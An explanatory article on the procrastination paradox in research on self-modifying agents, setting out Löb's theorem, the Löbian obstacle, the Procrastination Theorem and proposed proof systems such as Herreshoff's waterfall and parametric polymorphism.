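# The procrastination paradox in research on self-modifying agents

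## Agents that act on proofs, and the Löbian obstacle

The procrastination paradox is a problem in the theory of self-modifying agents, which are programs that choose actions to pursue a goal and can rewrite their own code or build other agents to continue the work. An agent whose goal is for a certain button to be pressed, at any time, may reason that a later version of itself will make sure this happens, and so leave the button alone. The later version has the same code and the same reasons, so it also leaves the button alone, and the button never gets pressed. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote up the paradox in December 2013 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that works on the mathematics of safe advanced AI.

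The procrastination paradox came out of work on the Löbian obstacle and is hard to understand without it. Both concern an agent's successor, which is either an agent it builds or the next version of itself, whether or not its code has changed. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) treats the two as opposite failures. An agent that trusts its successor's reasoning too much can put off an important task forever, while one that trusts it only as far as ordinary mathematics allows cannot approve even an obviously safe rewrite. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) still frames the subject this way, describing a search for conditions under which agents can reason about successors "without collapsing into inconsistency or conservatism".

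### An agent that needs a proof before it acts

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the basic model in a 2013 draft paper. Their agent has a goal and a theory, which is a set of axioms with rules of proof. It takes an action only after it has proved, in that theory, that the action will either achieve the goal or leave a harmless default in place. The same rule applies to building another agent. They wanted agents that "tile", meaning that each agent approves successors with its own design and goal, and those successors do the same, without end.

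Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the draft, argues for requiring proof because risks accumulate over repeated rewrites. If each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster through a thousand rewrites is about 37 percent. Testing a new version on sample problems always leaves some such risk. A proof is only as strong as its axioms, but if they are true, the thousandth proved rewrite is as safe as the first. Proof also suits this setting because a program that edits itself works, at least early on, inside a computer chip, where events follow fixed rules. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a bad tool for reasoning about the physical world, but think it is a natural one for reasoning about source code.

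Yudkowsky called the draft's content "very far off from how a realistic AI would work" but defended it by comparison with chess. A method for playing perfect chess on an infinitely fast computer is far from a working chess program, but someone who cannot describe that method is confused about the game and has no hope of writing the program. The draft likewise posed a problem precise enough to show when a proposed answer failed. A commenter under the post objected that there are so many possible models of a future AI that work on any one of them will almost certainly turn out to be irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that a formal starting point lets people state exactly what it cannot do, and that a list of such failures would itself be progress. His reply is a fair defence of starting with some formal model, but it gives no reason to expect this model's particular difficulties to reappear in others.

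### Approving a successor without predicting it

A successor is useful because it will work out things that its builder has not. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could not predict its moves. If they could have, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. *Vingean reflection* argues that they still had good grounds for the abstract belief that it was trying to win, because they knew how it searched through possible continuations. MIRI calls this sort of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. In the tiling work, it becomes a rule that the parent may reason about "every action the successor takes" but may not rely on knowing which actions those will be.

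So the parent has to argue in general terms that the successor will take only actions it has proved to be good, that whatever it proves is true, and that whatever it does will therefore be good.

Fallenstein and Soares build an agent that illustrates this argument. The agent has a fallback action. A clever but untrusted component, the suggester, proposes another action together with a proof, in a theory T, that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise. An outside observer can easily see that such an agent never does worse, in expectation, than its fallback, because it takes another action only when T proves that action at least as good, and T's theorems are true.

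Suppose the agent considers building a successor of the same kind and tries to reproduce the observer's argument inside T. From the successor's code, the agent can prove in T that the successor will always either fall back or take an action that is provably at least as good. To complete the argument, it must also prove in T the observer's last step, that whatever is provable in T is true.

### Consistency, soundness and strange numbers

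The two theories that matter most here are Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, and ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can do nearly all their work. A proof in either theory is a finite string of symbols that a program can check. Kurt Gödel showed how to code such strings as numbers. If T is one of these theories, the claim "φ is provable in T" then becomes the arithmetical claim that some number codes a proof of φ in T. Logicians write this claim □φ, and T itself may or may not prove it.

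A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, such as 0 = 1. It is sound if all its theorems are true of the ordinary natural numbers. Soundness implies consistency, but a consistent theory can be unsound. The usual example is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". PA is consistent, so the new axiom is false and the theory is unsound. The theory is still consistent, because if adding the axiom produced a contradiction, PA would prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent theory that contains PA and whose axioms a program can list.

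A theory can be consistent even if one of its axioms is false. A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms hold, and the standard model of arithmetic is the ordinary number sequence. By another theorem of Gödel's, every consistent theory has a model, so PA plus "PA is inconsistent" has one. It cannot be the standard model, because "PA is inconsistent" is false there. It contains the ordinary numbers and, beyond all of them, further elements called nonstandard numbers, which obey the same axioms. Inside the model, one of these nonstandard numbers counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1.

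A program can check the numbers in turn and halt if it ever finds a PA proof of 0 = 1. The enlarged theory proves that this program halts, but for each particular step, it also proves that the program does not halt at that step. No contradiction follows, because a proof is finite and cannot combine infinitely many separate refutations. This kind of theory is alarming for an agent to reason in if its goal is that something should happen eventually.

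The mathematician Nik Weaver ran into the same gap when he tried to repair Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, adds a predicate, "assertible", to a theory, which lets the enlarged system affirm that all its own theorems are assertible. He proves that if the starting theory is sound, the system never declares a false statement of arithmetic assertible. Consistency is not enough to guarantee this, because if the starting theory is the consistent theory PA plus "PA is inconsistent", the system declares 0 = 1 assertible.

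### Löb's theorem

The parent agent lacks trust, in a technical sense. A theory S trusts a theory T if, for every formula φ, S proves that for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true. Trust is thus a family of theorems, one for each formula. It implies that S proves T consistent. When φ is 0 = 1, the theorem is "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1" because 0 = 1 is false.

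A theory that trusted itself would thus prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. One might hope to rescue something by leaving 0 = 1 out and keeping the statements an agent needs, such as "if it is provable that this action is safe, then it is safe". Löb's theorem rules this out. It says that if a theory containing PA proves "if φ is provable here, then φ", then it already proves φ. Martin Löb published it in 1955, in answer to a question from the logician Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability. (They are all provable.)

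The proof uses three facts about provability in T.

- If T proves a statement, T also proves that the statement is provable, because checking a finished proof is a finite calculation.
- T proves that provability passes along implications: if "ψ implies χ" is provable and ψ is provable, then χ is provable.
- T proves the first fact about itself: if ψ is provable, then it is provable that ψ is provable, or □ψ → □□ψ.

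It also uses Gödel's technique for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. Suppose, then, that T proves □φ → φ.

1. Construct a sentence L for which T proves: L ↔ (□L → φ). In words, L says "if I am provable, then φ".
2. T proves □L → □(□L → φ). By step 1, L implies the sentence in brackets, so a proof of L yields a proof of that sentence.
3. T proves □L → (□□L → □φ). This applies the second fact to the provable implication in step 2.
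4. T proves □L → □□L. This is the third fact, with L for ψ.
5. T proves □L → □φ. Step 4 supplies what step 3 was waiting for. So far the argument has not used the supposition, and step 5 holds for any φ at all.
6. T proves □L → φ. Here the supposition □φ → φ comes in and turns "φ is provable" into "φ".
7. T proves L. Step 6 is exactly what L says, by step 1.
8. T proves □L. T has just proved L, and the first fact applies.
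9. T proves φ, from steps 6 and 8.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a contradiction. The survey also gives an example where Löb's theorem is helpful. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Löb's theorem implies that they both cooperate, even though it looks as if each must wait for the other.

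### The obstacle

If the agent's theory T proves □φ → φ for every φ, then by Löb's theorem it proves every φ, true or false. Fallenstein and Soares give the example that T would prove every available action to be at least as good as the fallback, so the verifier could accept anything the suggester proposed. If T is consistent, as mathematicians generally believe ZFC to be, it cannot prove □φ → φ for every φ. The agent can then prove that its successor will take only provably good actions, but it cannot conclude that those actions will be good, so it cannot approve the successor. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, remains even when the successor uses exactly the same theory and the agent has verified every line of its code.

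Weaver shows how odd this position is. Suppose a machine may take some action once it has established a statement A, and it builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory. If the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine can conclude only that A is provable. Before acting, it must fetch the proof and check it line by line, though it already knows what the result will be. This case is easy to fix by letting the machine act on "A is provable" as well as on A. Delegation is harder, because the parent must vouch in advance for every judgement the successor will ever make. Weaver notes that the difficulty disappears if the second agent only proves theorems and never acts. For a self-modifying machine, that means barring it from rewriting some of its code.

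The obstacle also applies to the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. This program rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares argue that it cannot justify a rewrite into another Gödel machine that uses the same theory. A second problem is that the machine must compare each rewrite with continuing unchanged as a Gödel machine. It cannot prove its own theory consistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that the best possible course of action is the best. The machine therefore cannot rule out that, if it stayed unchanged, it would choose that course because of a worthless proof, so it can never prove that a rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

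The obstacle can also arise outside formal arithmetic, because the proof of Löb's theorem needs only the three facts and a self-referring sentence. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, finds the same ingredients in standard logics of knowledge and belief. The most common logic of knowledge has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, which corresponds to self-trust. If self-referring sentences are added, it follows that the agent knows everything, including falsehoods. These logics normally contain no such sentences and are consistent as usually stated, but Ahrenbach argues that a logic of human-like reasoning should allow them, because people can understand "If I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2". Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason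 with probabilities.

### A shrinking supply of trust

Suppose T0 is ZFC, and each later theory, T1, T2 and so on, adds to the one before it axioms stating that whatever the earlier theory proves is true. All of these theories are consistent if ZFC plus the existence of an inaccessible cardinal, a certain large infinite set, is consistent. An agent that reasons in T7 can then approve a successor that reasons in T6. But as Fallenstein and Soares observe, after seven rewrites the successor reasons in T0, and this argument cannot justify an eighth.

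Starting with a stronger theory does not let the chain of successors continue forever. One can define a theory that sits above T0, T1, T2 and so on and trusts all of them, but its successor has to use some specific Tn, which leaves only n more steps. Adding further infinite levels does not help either, because every descending sequence of such levels is finite. Each generation can also prove less than its parent, which works against self-improvement. For example, T7 proves that T6 is consistent, but T6 does not.

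## The paradox and its formal statement

An agent that trusted its successors' reasoning outright could approve them freely, but the procrastination paradox is an example of the problems such trust can cause. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists Yudkowsky's note on the paradox among seven short reports from that December's workshop. Several of the results built on workshops in July and November, and on work that Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein and others did in between.

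### The button

In Fallenstein and Soares's version, an agent has the goal that someone press a certain button, no matter when. At each time step, the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step, so its successor is itself, one step later.

The agent considers doing nothing and reasons as follows.

1. At the next step, I will either press the button or leave it alone.
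2. If I press it then, my goal is achieved.
3. If I leave it alone, that will be because I have found an argument that a press will still come later.
4. My arguments are reliable, so in that case a press will indeed come later.
5. Either way my goal is achieved, so I lose nothing by waiting now.

So the agent waits. At the next step it is in the same situation, reasons the same way and waits again, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares named the paradox after the person who is always planning to do some piece of work "later". The agent fails because it has a false belief about its own future, not because it is lazy or loses interest in its goal. It would press the button at once if it doubted that a later press would come.

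The story depends on five premises.

- The chain of successors has no end.
- Each agent trusts its successor's proofs of the statement "a later agent will press the button".
- A late press is worth as much as an early one.
- An agent waits only if it has proved that a later agent will press.
- If it has no such proof, it presses.

If the chain had a last agent, that agent could not prove that a later one would press the button, so it would press the button itself, and all the earlier agents would have been right to wait. In an endless chain, each agent's reason for waiting depends on its successor's reason, and none of these reasons depends on an actual press, so the argument resembles a proof by induction that lacks a base case.

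The paradox also depends on the premise about timing. Suppose each step of delay cut the value of a press by a tenth. The agent could then argue only that waiting is worth at least 0.9 times as much as pressing now, which does not justify waiting.

The last two premises describe a cautious agent, yet oddly they help cause the paradox. Because the agent never waits without a proof, anyone who sees it wait can infer that it has one. Step 3 relies on this inference. A careless agent, which sometimes waited for no reason, would give its predecessor no grounds for thinking that waiting was safe.

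### One theory that trusts itself

Fallenstein and Soares formalise the story with their suggester-verifier agent, which takes a suggested action only if a proof in its theory T shows that the action is at least as good as the fallback. Here the fallback is to press. Expected utility, written EU, runs from 0 to 1, and the two actions have these values:

EU(press) = 1

EU(wait) = EU(whatever the same agent does at the next step)

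Suppose that T trusts itself. Gödel's technique for self-reference lets us write down such a theory as an extension of ZFC. The suggester can then prove in T that waiting is acceptable.

1. The agent's code shows that its next action will be either the fallback, which is to press, or an action that T proves to be at least as good as pressing.
2. T trusts itself, so an action that T proves to be at least as good as pressing really is at least as good.
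3. In both cases, the next action is worth at least as much as pressing, which is worth 1.
4. Waiting now is worth whatever the next action is worth, so waiting is worth at least 1.

The verifier finds this proof valid and lets the agent wait. The same proof is valid at every later step. It follows the general argument by which Fallenstein and Soares had hoped to justify harmless rewrites. That argument makes two assumptions about the environment: that the action hands control to the successor, and that the successor's fallback is no worse than the agent's own. Both hold here, since the successor is the same agent with the same fallback, so checking them would not reveal the problem.

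If the agent presses at the next step, the equation for EU(wait) gives waiting a value of 1. If the agent always waits, the equation only sets EU(wait) equal to itself, so any number satisfies it. In the problem as described, an agent that never presses never achieves its goal, so the value of waiting forever is 0. T nevertheless proves that the value is at least 1.

The four steps show only that waiting is as good as pressing, so they would not justify waiting if the rule required a strict improvement over the agent's fallback. But if each step of waiting also brought a small benefit, the same reasoning would show that waiting was strictly better, and the agent would collect small benefits forever without pressing the button.

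A more serious weakness of this version is that T is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, T proves every statement, including that waiting is acceptable. A reader could fairly conclude that the example just illustrates what goes wrong in any inconsistent theory.

Fallenstein and Soares draw a different conclusion. They tell the button story to address the suspicion that Löb's theorem causes trouble only for agents that use formal proofs. The story's informal reasoning uses no facts about formal proofs and requires only that the agent trust its successor's reasoning enough. They note that versions of this reasoning also undermined two separate attempts to get around the Löbian obstacle, one of which replaced proofs with probabilities. However, showing that too much trust is a problem in its own right requires a case in which the agents' theories are consistent.

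### An endless sequence of theories

Such a case arises if each agent in an infinite sequence reasons in its own theory, agent 0 in T(0), agent 1 in T(1), and so on. Every theory extends PA and proves, for each sentence φ, that if the next theory proves φ, then φ is true. No theory has to prove this about itself, so Löb's theorem does not immediately make any of them inconsistent.

Consistent sequences of this kind exist. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes one from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work, known as Herreshoff's waterfall. Each theory in it proves, for every formula φ and every number x, that if the next theory proves φ(x), then φ(x) is true. Fallenstein notes that these theories, though consistent, are unsound.

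Yudkowsky's note presents a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, sometimes called the Procrastination Theorem. If every theory in an endless sequence extends PA and proves the next one sound, then none of them is true of the ordinary natural numbers. Choosing the axioms more carefully therefore cannot repair such a sequence. The proof formalizes the button story in arithmetic.

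The proof requires a single program that lists the axioms of T(n) when given n. Without one, arithmetic might have no formula for "T(n) proves φ" with n as a variable. An agent that will build its successors needs such a program anyway.

Let P(n) stand for "agent n presses the button", and define it by the agents' rule of conduct:

P(n) holds exactly when T(n) does not prove "for some k greater than n, P(k)".

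This definition mentions P on both sides, but Gödel's technique for self-reference makes it legitimate, as it did for the sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem. The definition is idealised, because no program can always establish that a statement has no proof. A real agent would have to search up to some limit and then press the button. The outcome is the same if the limit is high enough for the search to find the proof that follows.

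The first four steps take place inside T(n), for any n.

1. By the definition of P, either agent n+1 presses, or T(n+1) proves that some agent after n+1 presses.
2. If agent n+1 presses, then some agent after n presses.
3. If T(n+1) proves that some agent after n+1 presses, then this is true, because T(n) trusts T(n+1). That agent also comes after n.
4. In both cases, some agent after n presses. T(n) has now proved this statement.

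The rest of the argument takes place outside the theories.

5. Steps 1 to 4 work for every n, so for every n, T(n) proves that some agent after n presses.
6. By the definition of P, an agent whose theory proves this does not press. So no agent ever presses.
7. The statement that T(n) proved in step 4 is therefore false. Every theory in the sequence has a false theorem, and none is sound.

The proof uses very little of the trust that the theorem assumes. Each theory has to trust the next only on the statement that some later agent presses the button. Withholding trust from strange or self-referential statements that no one cares about would therefore not block the proof, because the proof relies on a statement that the agents need to delegate their task.

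The theorem also implies that in any endless sequence of sound theories, trust between neighbours must fail infinitely often. If it failed only finitely often, the theories after the last failure would form an endless sequence in which each trusted the next, and by the theorem they would be unsound. In a finite sequence, sound theories can still each trust the next, as in the descent from T7 to T0.

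Any false theorem in the chain is also a theorem of every earlier theory. Suppose T(n+1) proves some statement. Its proof is finite, so T(n) can prove that the statement is provable in T(n+1). By the trust condition, T(n) then proves the statement itself. The same argument applies at each step, so T(n) proves everything that any of its successors proves. T(0), for example, proves that some agent after agent 1,000 presses, that some agent after agent 1,000,000 presses, and likewise for any other specific number.

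### Why the theories can remain consistent

T(0) may seem inconsistent, because it proves that some agent presses but can also prove, for each particular agent, that this agent does not press. For example, T(5) proves that some agent after agent 5 presses. T(0) can verify that proof and conclude, by the definition of P, that agent 5 does not press. The same reasoning works for any other agent.

Logicians call a theory like this omega-inconsistent. It proves that some number has a property, but it also proves, for each particular number 0, 1, 2 and so on, that it lacks the property. PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is another example. Like that theory, T(0) can be consistent because no single proof can combine its infinitely many separate proofs, one for each agent.

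To contradict itself, T(0) would need a single argument that covers every agent. If T(0) could prove that every theory in the sequence trusts the next, it could carry out steps 1 to 6 for all n at once and conclude that no agent presses, which would contradict its own theorem that some agent does. So in a consistent sequence, every theory trusts the next, but T(0) cannot prove that they all do. Fallenstein makes a similar point about a related sequence, in which each theory proves only that the next is consistent. PA can prove this for any particular theory in the sequence but cannot prove it for all of them, because otherwise T(0) would be inconsistent.

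Weaver shows that a gap between particular cases and the general statement exists in every consistent theory that contains PA and whose axioms a program can list. Take such a theory S and the statement "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S", for a number g. S proves that, for every g, this statement is provable in S, because if g does not code such a proof, a finite calculation confirms it, and if g does, S is inconsistent and proves everything. But S cannot prove that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, because then it would prove its own consistency. So S can prove that every case is provable in S and still be unable to prove the general statement. In the button example, T(0) proves every case and also proves that the general statement is false.

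The same comparison explains why the suggester-verifier version leads to a contradiction and Herreshoff's waterfall does not. When all the agents use a single self-trusting theory, one proof of trust covers all of them, so the general argument can be made inside the theory and the contradiction follows. In the waterfall, the theory changes at every step, so each step requires proving a new fact about trust, and no single proof has to cover them all.

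The agents' false belief is easiest to see in a model of T(0). In any such model, an agent that presses the button has a nonstandard number. In effect, the agents' theory allows for a timeline that continues past every step that will ever arrive, and the press occurs in that extra part.

Experience cannot correct this belief. The agent's theory already implies that the button will be untouched at step 10, step 1,000 and any other specific step. After a billion steps without a press, every observation agrees with the theory's predictions, and the agent still has a valid proof that a press is coming.

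### How ZFC avoids the paradox

If the agent uses plain ZFC at every step, its argument for waiting stops after the first step, because ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove that everything it proves is true. This limitation is the Löbian obstacle, and Fallenstein and Soares point out that it has a good effect here. The agent cannot justify waiting, so it takes its fallback action and presses the button.

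The failure of one argument for waiting does not rule out others in ZFC, but a further argument does, provided that never pressing is assigned a value of 0. Suppose the suggester found a ZFC proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing. The agent would accept it and wait. One can prove this in ZFC by tracing the agent's code, and because the agent and its situation are the same at every step, one can also prove in ZFC that the agent waits forever. ZFC would then prove that waiting is worth 0, which contradicts the proof the suggester found. Therefore, if ZFC is consistent, no such proof exists, and the agent presses at the first step.

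Weaver describes a machine that may act once it has established A. Suppose it has proved "A, or A is provable". Both possibilities seem to justify the action, since whatever is provable should be true, but the machine cannot derive A. Letting it act on "A is provable" as well as on A would not help, because it has established neither statement separately. Weaver, who credits this formulation to Cameron Freer, regards the machine's inaction as a paradox that needs a remedy. In the button example, however, A is the statement that waiting is at least as good as pressing, and the agent decides correctly only because it cannot get from "A, or A is provable" to A.

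ZFC is still not a satisfactory choice for self-modifying agents. The agent presses the button because it cannot justify waiting, and for the same reason it cannot justify a rewrite that would only make its code faster. The procrastination paradox and the Löbian obstacle thus come from opposite answers to whether the agent may assume that what its successor proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle "must take care not to reintroduce this paradox".

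## Proof systems that allow trust without endless delay

If an agent's theory is sound, the agent can safely wait once it has proved that a later agent will press the button, because what it has proved is true. But by the Procrastination Theorem, the theories in an endless line cannot all be sound if each one trusts the next on every statement. A designer therefore has to let the line end, accept an unsound theory, limit trust to certain statements, or change the goal. Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Fallenstein and their colleagues tried all of these.

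### A limited number of delays

The finite hierarchy, which descends from a theory such as T7 to T0 (plain ZFC), avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem because no theory in it proves its own soundness.

Suppose an agent that reasons in T7 faces the button, and each agent that waits passes the choice to a successor one level down. Because T7 trusts T6, the usual argument justifies waiting, and the agents at levels 6 to 1 can reason the same way. The agent at level 0 has only ZFC, so it presses the button. The agents therefore delay at most seven times, with a justification each time.

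The drawback is that someone must fix the number of rewrites in advance. Fallenstein (2012), in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, builds a similar hierarchy on PA and remarks that the agent at the bottom "has run out of math to believe in". A designer can, however, start at level one billion. A reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) counted such towers among the "easier ways out" of the obstacle, while granting that MIRI had reason to find them unsatisfying. The limit could be acceptable for a machine that will rewrite itself only a few thousand times, but that machine could also put off pressing the button a few thousand times, which is harmless only if the timing does not matter.

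### Herreshoff's waterfall

Herreshoff's waterfall removes the limit by attaching a condition to the trust. The condition concerns ZF, which is ZFC without one of its axioms, the axiom of choice. For each number n:

T(n) = PA + "if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then whatever T(n+1) proves is true"

The part in quotation marks stands for a family of axioms, one for each formula. Each theory refers to the next, but Gödel's technique for self-reference gives a single program that lists the axioms of all the theories.

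For any particular n, PA can decode the number and check whether it is a proof that ZF is inconsistent. If ZF is consistent, no number is such a proof, so T(12) trusts T(13), T(13) trusts T(14), and so on without end. But PA cannot prove that no number is such a proof, because that would amount to proving ZF consistent. The condition therefore makes no difference in any single case, but it blocks the general proof of trust that would make the theories inconsistent. According to Weaver, each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start.

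The theories are consistent if ZF is. The following proof adapts one that Fallenstein gives for a related sequence. The first four steps take place inside ZF.

1. Suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Then some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Let N be the smallest.
2. At N the condition fails, so the extra axioms of T(N) have no force, and T(N) proves exactly what PA proves.
3. At every smaller number the condition holds. So T(N−1) is PA plus trust in PA, T(N−2) is PA plus trust in T(N−1), and so on up to T(0). This is a finite hierarchy with PA at the bottom.
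4. ZF proves that PA is sound, and therefore that every theory in this finite hierarchy is sound. So T(0) is consistent.
5. ZF has now proved "if ZF is inconsistent, then T(0) is consistent". Equivalently, it has proved "if T(0) is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".
6. Suppose that T(0) really were inconsistent. ZF could verify the contradiction by a finite calculation and conclude, from step 5, that ZF is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent.

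So if ZF is consistent, T(0) is too. The later theories prove nothing that T(0) does not, so they are also consistent.

The theories are nevertheless wrong about ZF, which T(0) proves to be inconsistent. T(0) can prove that if ZF is consistent, every number passes the check and every theory in the sequence trusts the next. The proof of the Procrastination Theorem then applies to all the agents at once and shows that none of them ever presses the button. But T(0) also proves that some agent does press it, which contradicts the assumption that ZF is consistent.

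This explains the agent's behaviour at the button rather well. According to its theory, some number N encodes a contradiction in ZF, and the agent that reasons in T(N) has only PA, so it cannot approve a successor like itself. The first agent therefore expects its line of successors to end, as it would in a finite hierarchy, where waiting would be fine because the last agent would press the button. But T(0) also proves, of each particular number, that it is not N, so the expected end never arrives. The waterfall allows any number of rewrites with full trust at each one, but the agent never presses the button.

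### Trusting only what a counterexample could refute

Christiano and Fallenstein's consistency waterfall keeps the condition but promises less:

T(n) = PA + "if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then T(n+1) is consistent"

The consistency proof carries over with small changes, and soundness now follows from it. T(n) adds only one axiom to PA, and this axiom is true because T(n+1) is consistent. The same step fails for Herreshoff's waterfall because its axioms state that T(n+1)'s theorems are true, and consistency alone does not guarantee that.

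Consistency is still enough for trusting proofs of Π1 statements, which have the form "every number passes some mechanical check." Suppose T(n+1) proves a false Π1 statement. Then some number fails the check, and T(n+1) can prove this by carrying out the check on that number, so T(n+1) is inconsistent. T(n) can formalize this argument, and it proves that T(n+1) is consistent, so it also proves that any Π1 statement provable in T(n+1) is true.

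Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world". If a computer could in principle simulate the world up to any time t, it could check whether the world still exists at t, and the goal is met if the world exists at every t. An agent with this goal can approve an endless line of successors.

The statement "some agent eventually presses the button" has a different form. If it is false, no finite stretch of history can show that. T(n+1) could therefore prove the statement even if it were false, without contradicting itself, so T(n) cannot infer the statement from T(n+1)'s consistency. The usual argument for waiting fails, and the agent presses the button unless it finds another argument. Another argument would be harmless, because the theory is sound and a later agent would in fact press the button.

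This safety has a drawback whenever the agent has a good reason to delegate. Suppose the agent cannot reach the button and has to build a robot that will choose when to press it. If the robot will act on a proof that a press will come "eventually", the agent has no general reason to trust that proof. A deadline helps because a finite calculation can settle whether some agent presses by, say, step 1,000, so the agent can trust the robot's proof that this will happen. The robot may then wait until step 1,000, but it cannot justify waiting any longer.

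The theories still get weaker along the line, since T(n) proves that T(n+1) is consistent and T(n+1) does not prove this itself. Fallenstein shows that this loss is limited when measured by proof-theoretic ordinals, a standard way of comparing the strength of theories. No sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectured that they all have the same ordinal as PA, but had not had time to check. The condition also doesn't have to refer to ZFC, since it can use a contradiction in T(0) instead.

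### Turning a sum of rewards into a Π1 statement

Goals of the form "never let this happen" cover only part of what a designer might want. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that collect a reward between 0 and 1 at every time step and give later steps less weight, so that the weights have a finite sum. To take action a instead of its fallback b, such an agent needs a proof that

total weighted reward after a ≥ total weighted reward after b

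Both totals are infinite sums, so it is not obvious how a finite calculation could expose a false claim of this kind. Fallenstein and Soares replace it with an equivalent claim, that for every pair of times S and S′,

(weighted reward after a, up to S) + (all the weight after S) ≥ (weighted reward after b, up to S′)

The left side is the highest total a could still reach, given its rewards up to S, and the right side is the lowest total b could end up with, given its rewards up to S′. If a is worse than b, the inequality fails once S and S′ are large enough. A program can check the inequality for each pair of times if the rewards, the weights and their sum are all fractions it can calculate. The claim is then a Π1 statement, and an agent in the consistency waterfall can trust its successor's proof of it.

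In the button example with weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2, suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step from the press on. Pressing now is worth 2. Waiting one step and then pressing is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1, waiting two steps is worth 1/2, and never pressing is worth 0. To justify waiting, the agent would have to prove that waiting is worth at least 2. Setting S to the first step and S′ to the second refutes this. By the end of the first step, waiting has earned nothing, and the remaining weights add up to 1, so it can earn at most 1. Pressing now earns 1 + 1/2 = 3/2 by the end of the second step. Since 1 is less than 3/2, no consistent theory containing PA can prove the claim, and the agent presses at once.

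The agent can still delay when waiting brings more reward. Suppose the machine behind the button is still warming up, so pressing now would bring a reward of only 1/3 at each step, while pressing at any later step would bring 1. Pressing now is then worth 2/3. If the agent waits, its successor's fallback is to press for the full reward, which is worth 1. The successor will do something else only if it proves that the alternative is at least as good. The agent can trust that proof, so it can justify waiting. Its successor then faces the earlier problem, with all the weights halved, and presses.

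The construction works by changing the goal. With these weights, a press that comes after twenty steps is worth about two millionths, so an agent would give up almost anything in the distant future for a small gain today. A designer can choose weights that shrink more slowly, but their sum must stay finite, and the construction cannot represent an agent that does not care when the press comes.

### Safety for an unspecified number of steps

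Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism lets every agent in the line use the same theory. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* introduces it through a game. In each round, an opponent shows the player a program. The player can stop and keep the current score, or double the score and let that program play the next round. A program can also self-destruct, which loses everything. The player should therefore accept only programs that never self-destruct and that accept only programs with the same property.

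One could write a player that recognises its own code and accepts exact copies. In the discussion under the post, Yudkowsky objected that such solutions treat "modify self" differently from other actions, so the agent could not use them to build a copy of itself out of transistors. Fallenstein wanted the player to approve a copy by general reasoning instead.

Let PA(0) be PA, and let PA(n+1) be PA plus trust in PA(n). The new theory, PAκ, extends PA with a constant κ, which stands for an unspecified number, and with trust in PA(κ). The player accepts a program if it finds a proof in PAκ that the program is "safe for κ steps", meaning that no chain of up to κ handovers starting from that program ends in self-destruction.

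1. If the copy accepts a program p, then PAκ proves that p is safe for κ steps.
2. PAκ assumes nothing about the size of κ, so the proof still works with any number n in its place. It then becomes a proof in PA(n+1) that p is safe for n steps.
3. If κ is 0, there is nothing to show. Otherwise let n be κ−1. Then PA(κ) proves that p is safe for κ−1 steps.
4. PAκ trusts PA(κ), so p really is safe for κ−1 steps.
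5. The copy therefore accepts only programs that are safe for κ−1 steps, which makes the copy itself safe for κ steps.

The argument loses one level of trust, but handing over control uses up one step, so the two losses cancel. The copy starts with its own κ, so the line of copies can continue forever. An outside observer who believes all the theories PA(n) can substitute every number for κ and conclude that the accepted programs never self-destruct. A reader found a problem with the proof in the original post, and Fallenstein replaced it with a new version.

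Löb's theorem does not apply because PAκ trusts PA(κ) and not itself. Nate Soares explained online that the method's agents think they might become inconsistent after the κth step, but that this does not matter for their goals, which concern only earlier steps.

Suppose the goal is for some agent to press the button within κ steps. The agent cannot prove that κ is greater than 0, so it cannot justify waiting, and it presses the button. But if it needed three steps to walk to the button, it could not prove that it would succeed, because κ might be 2. According to Soares, the basic method requires a designer to split the goal into statements about individual time steps. He mentioned a more powerful version, also by Fallenstein, that can express some eventual goals, such as one that an agent must achieve at some point but whose deadline it can put off choosing for a while. Some goals were still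 hard to express, which Soares connected with the procrastination paradox and with the consistency waterfall's restriction to Π1 goals.

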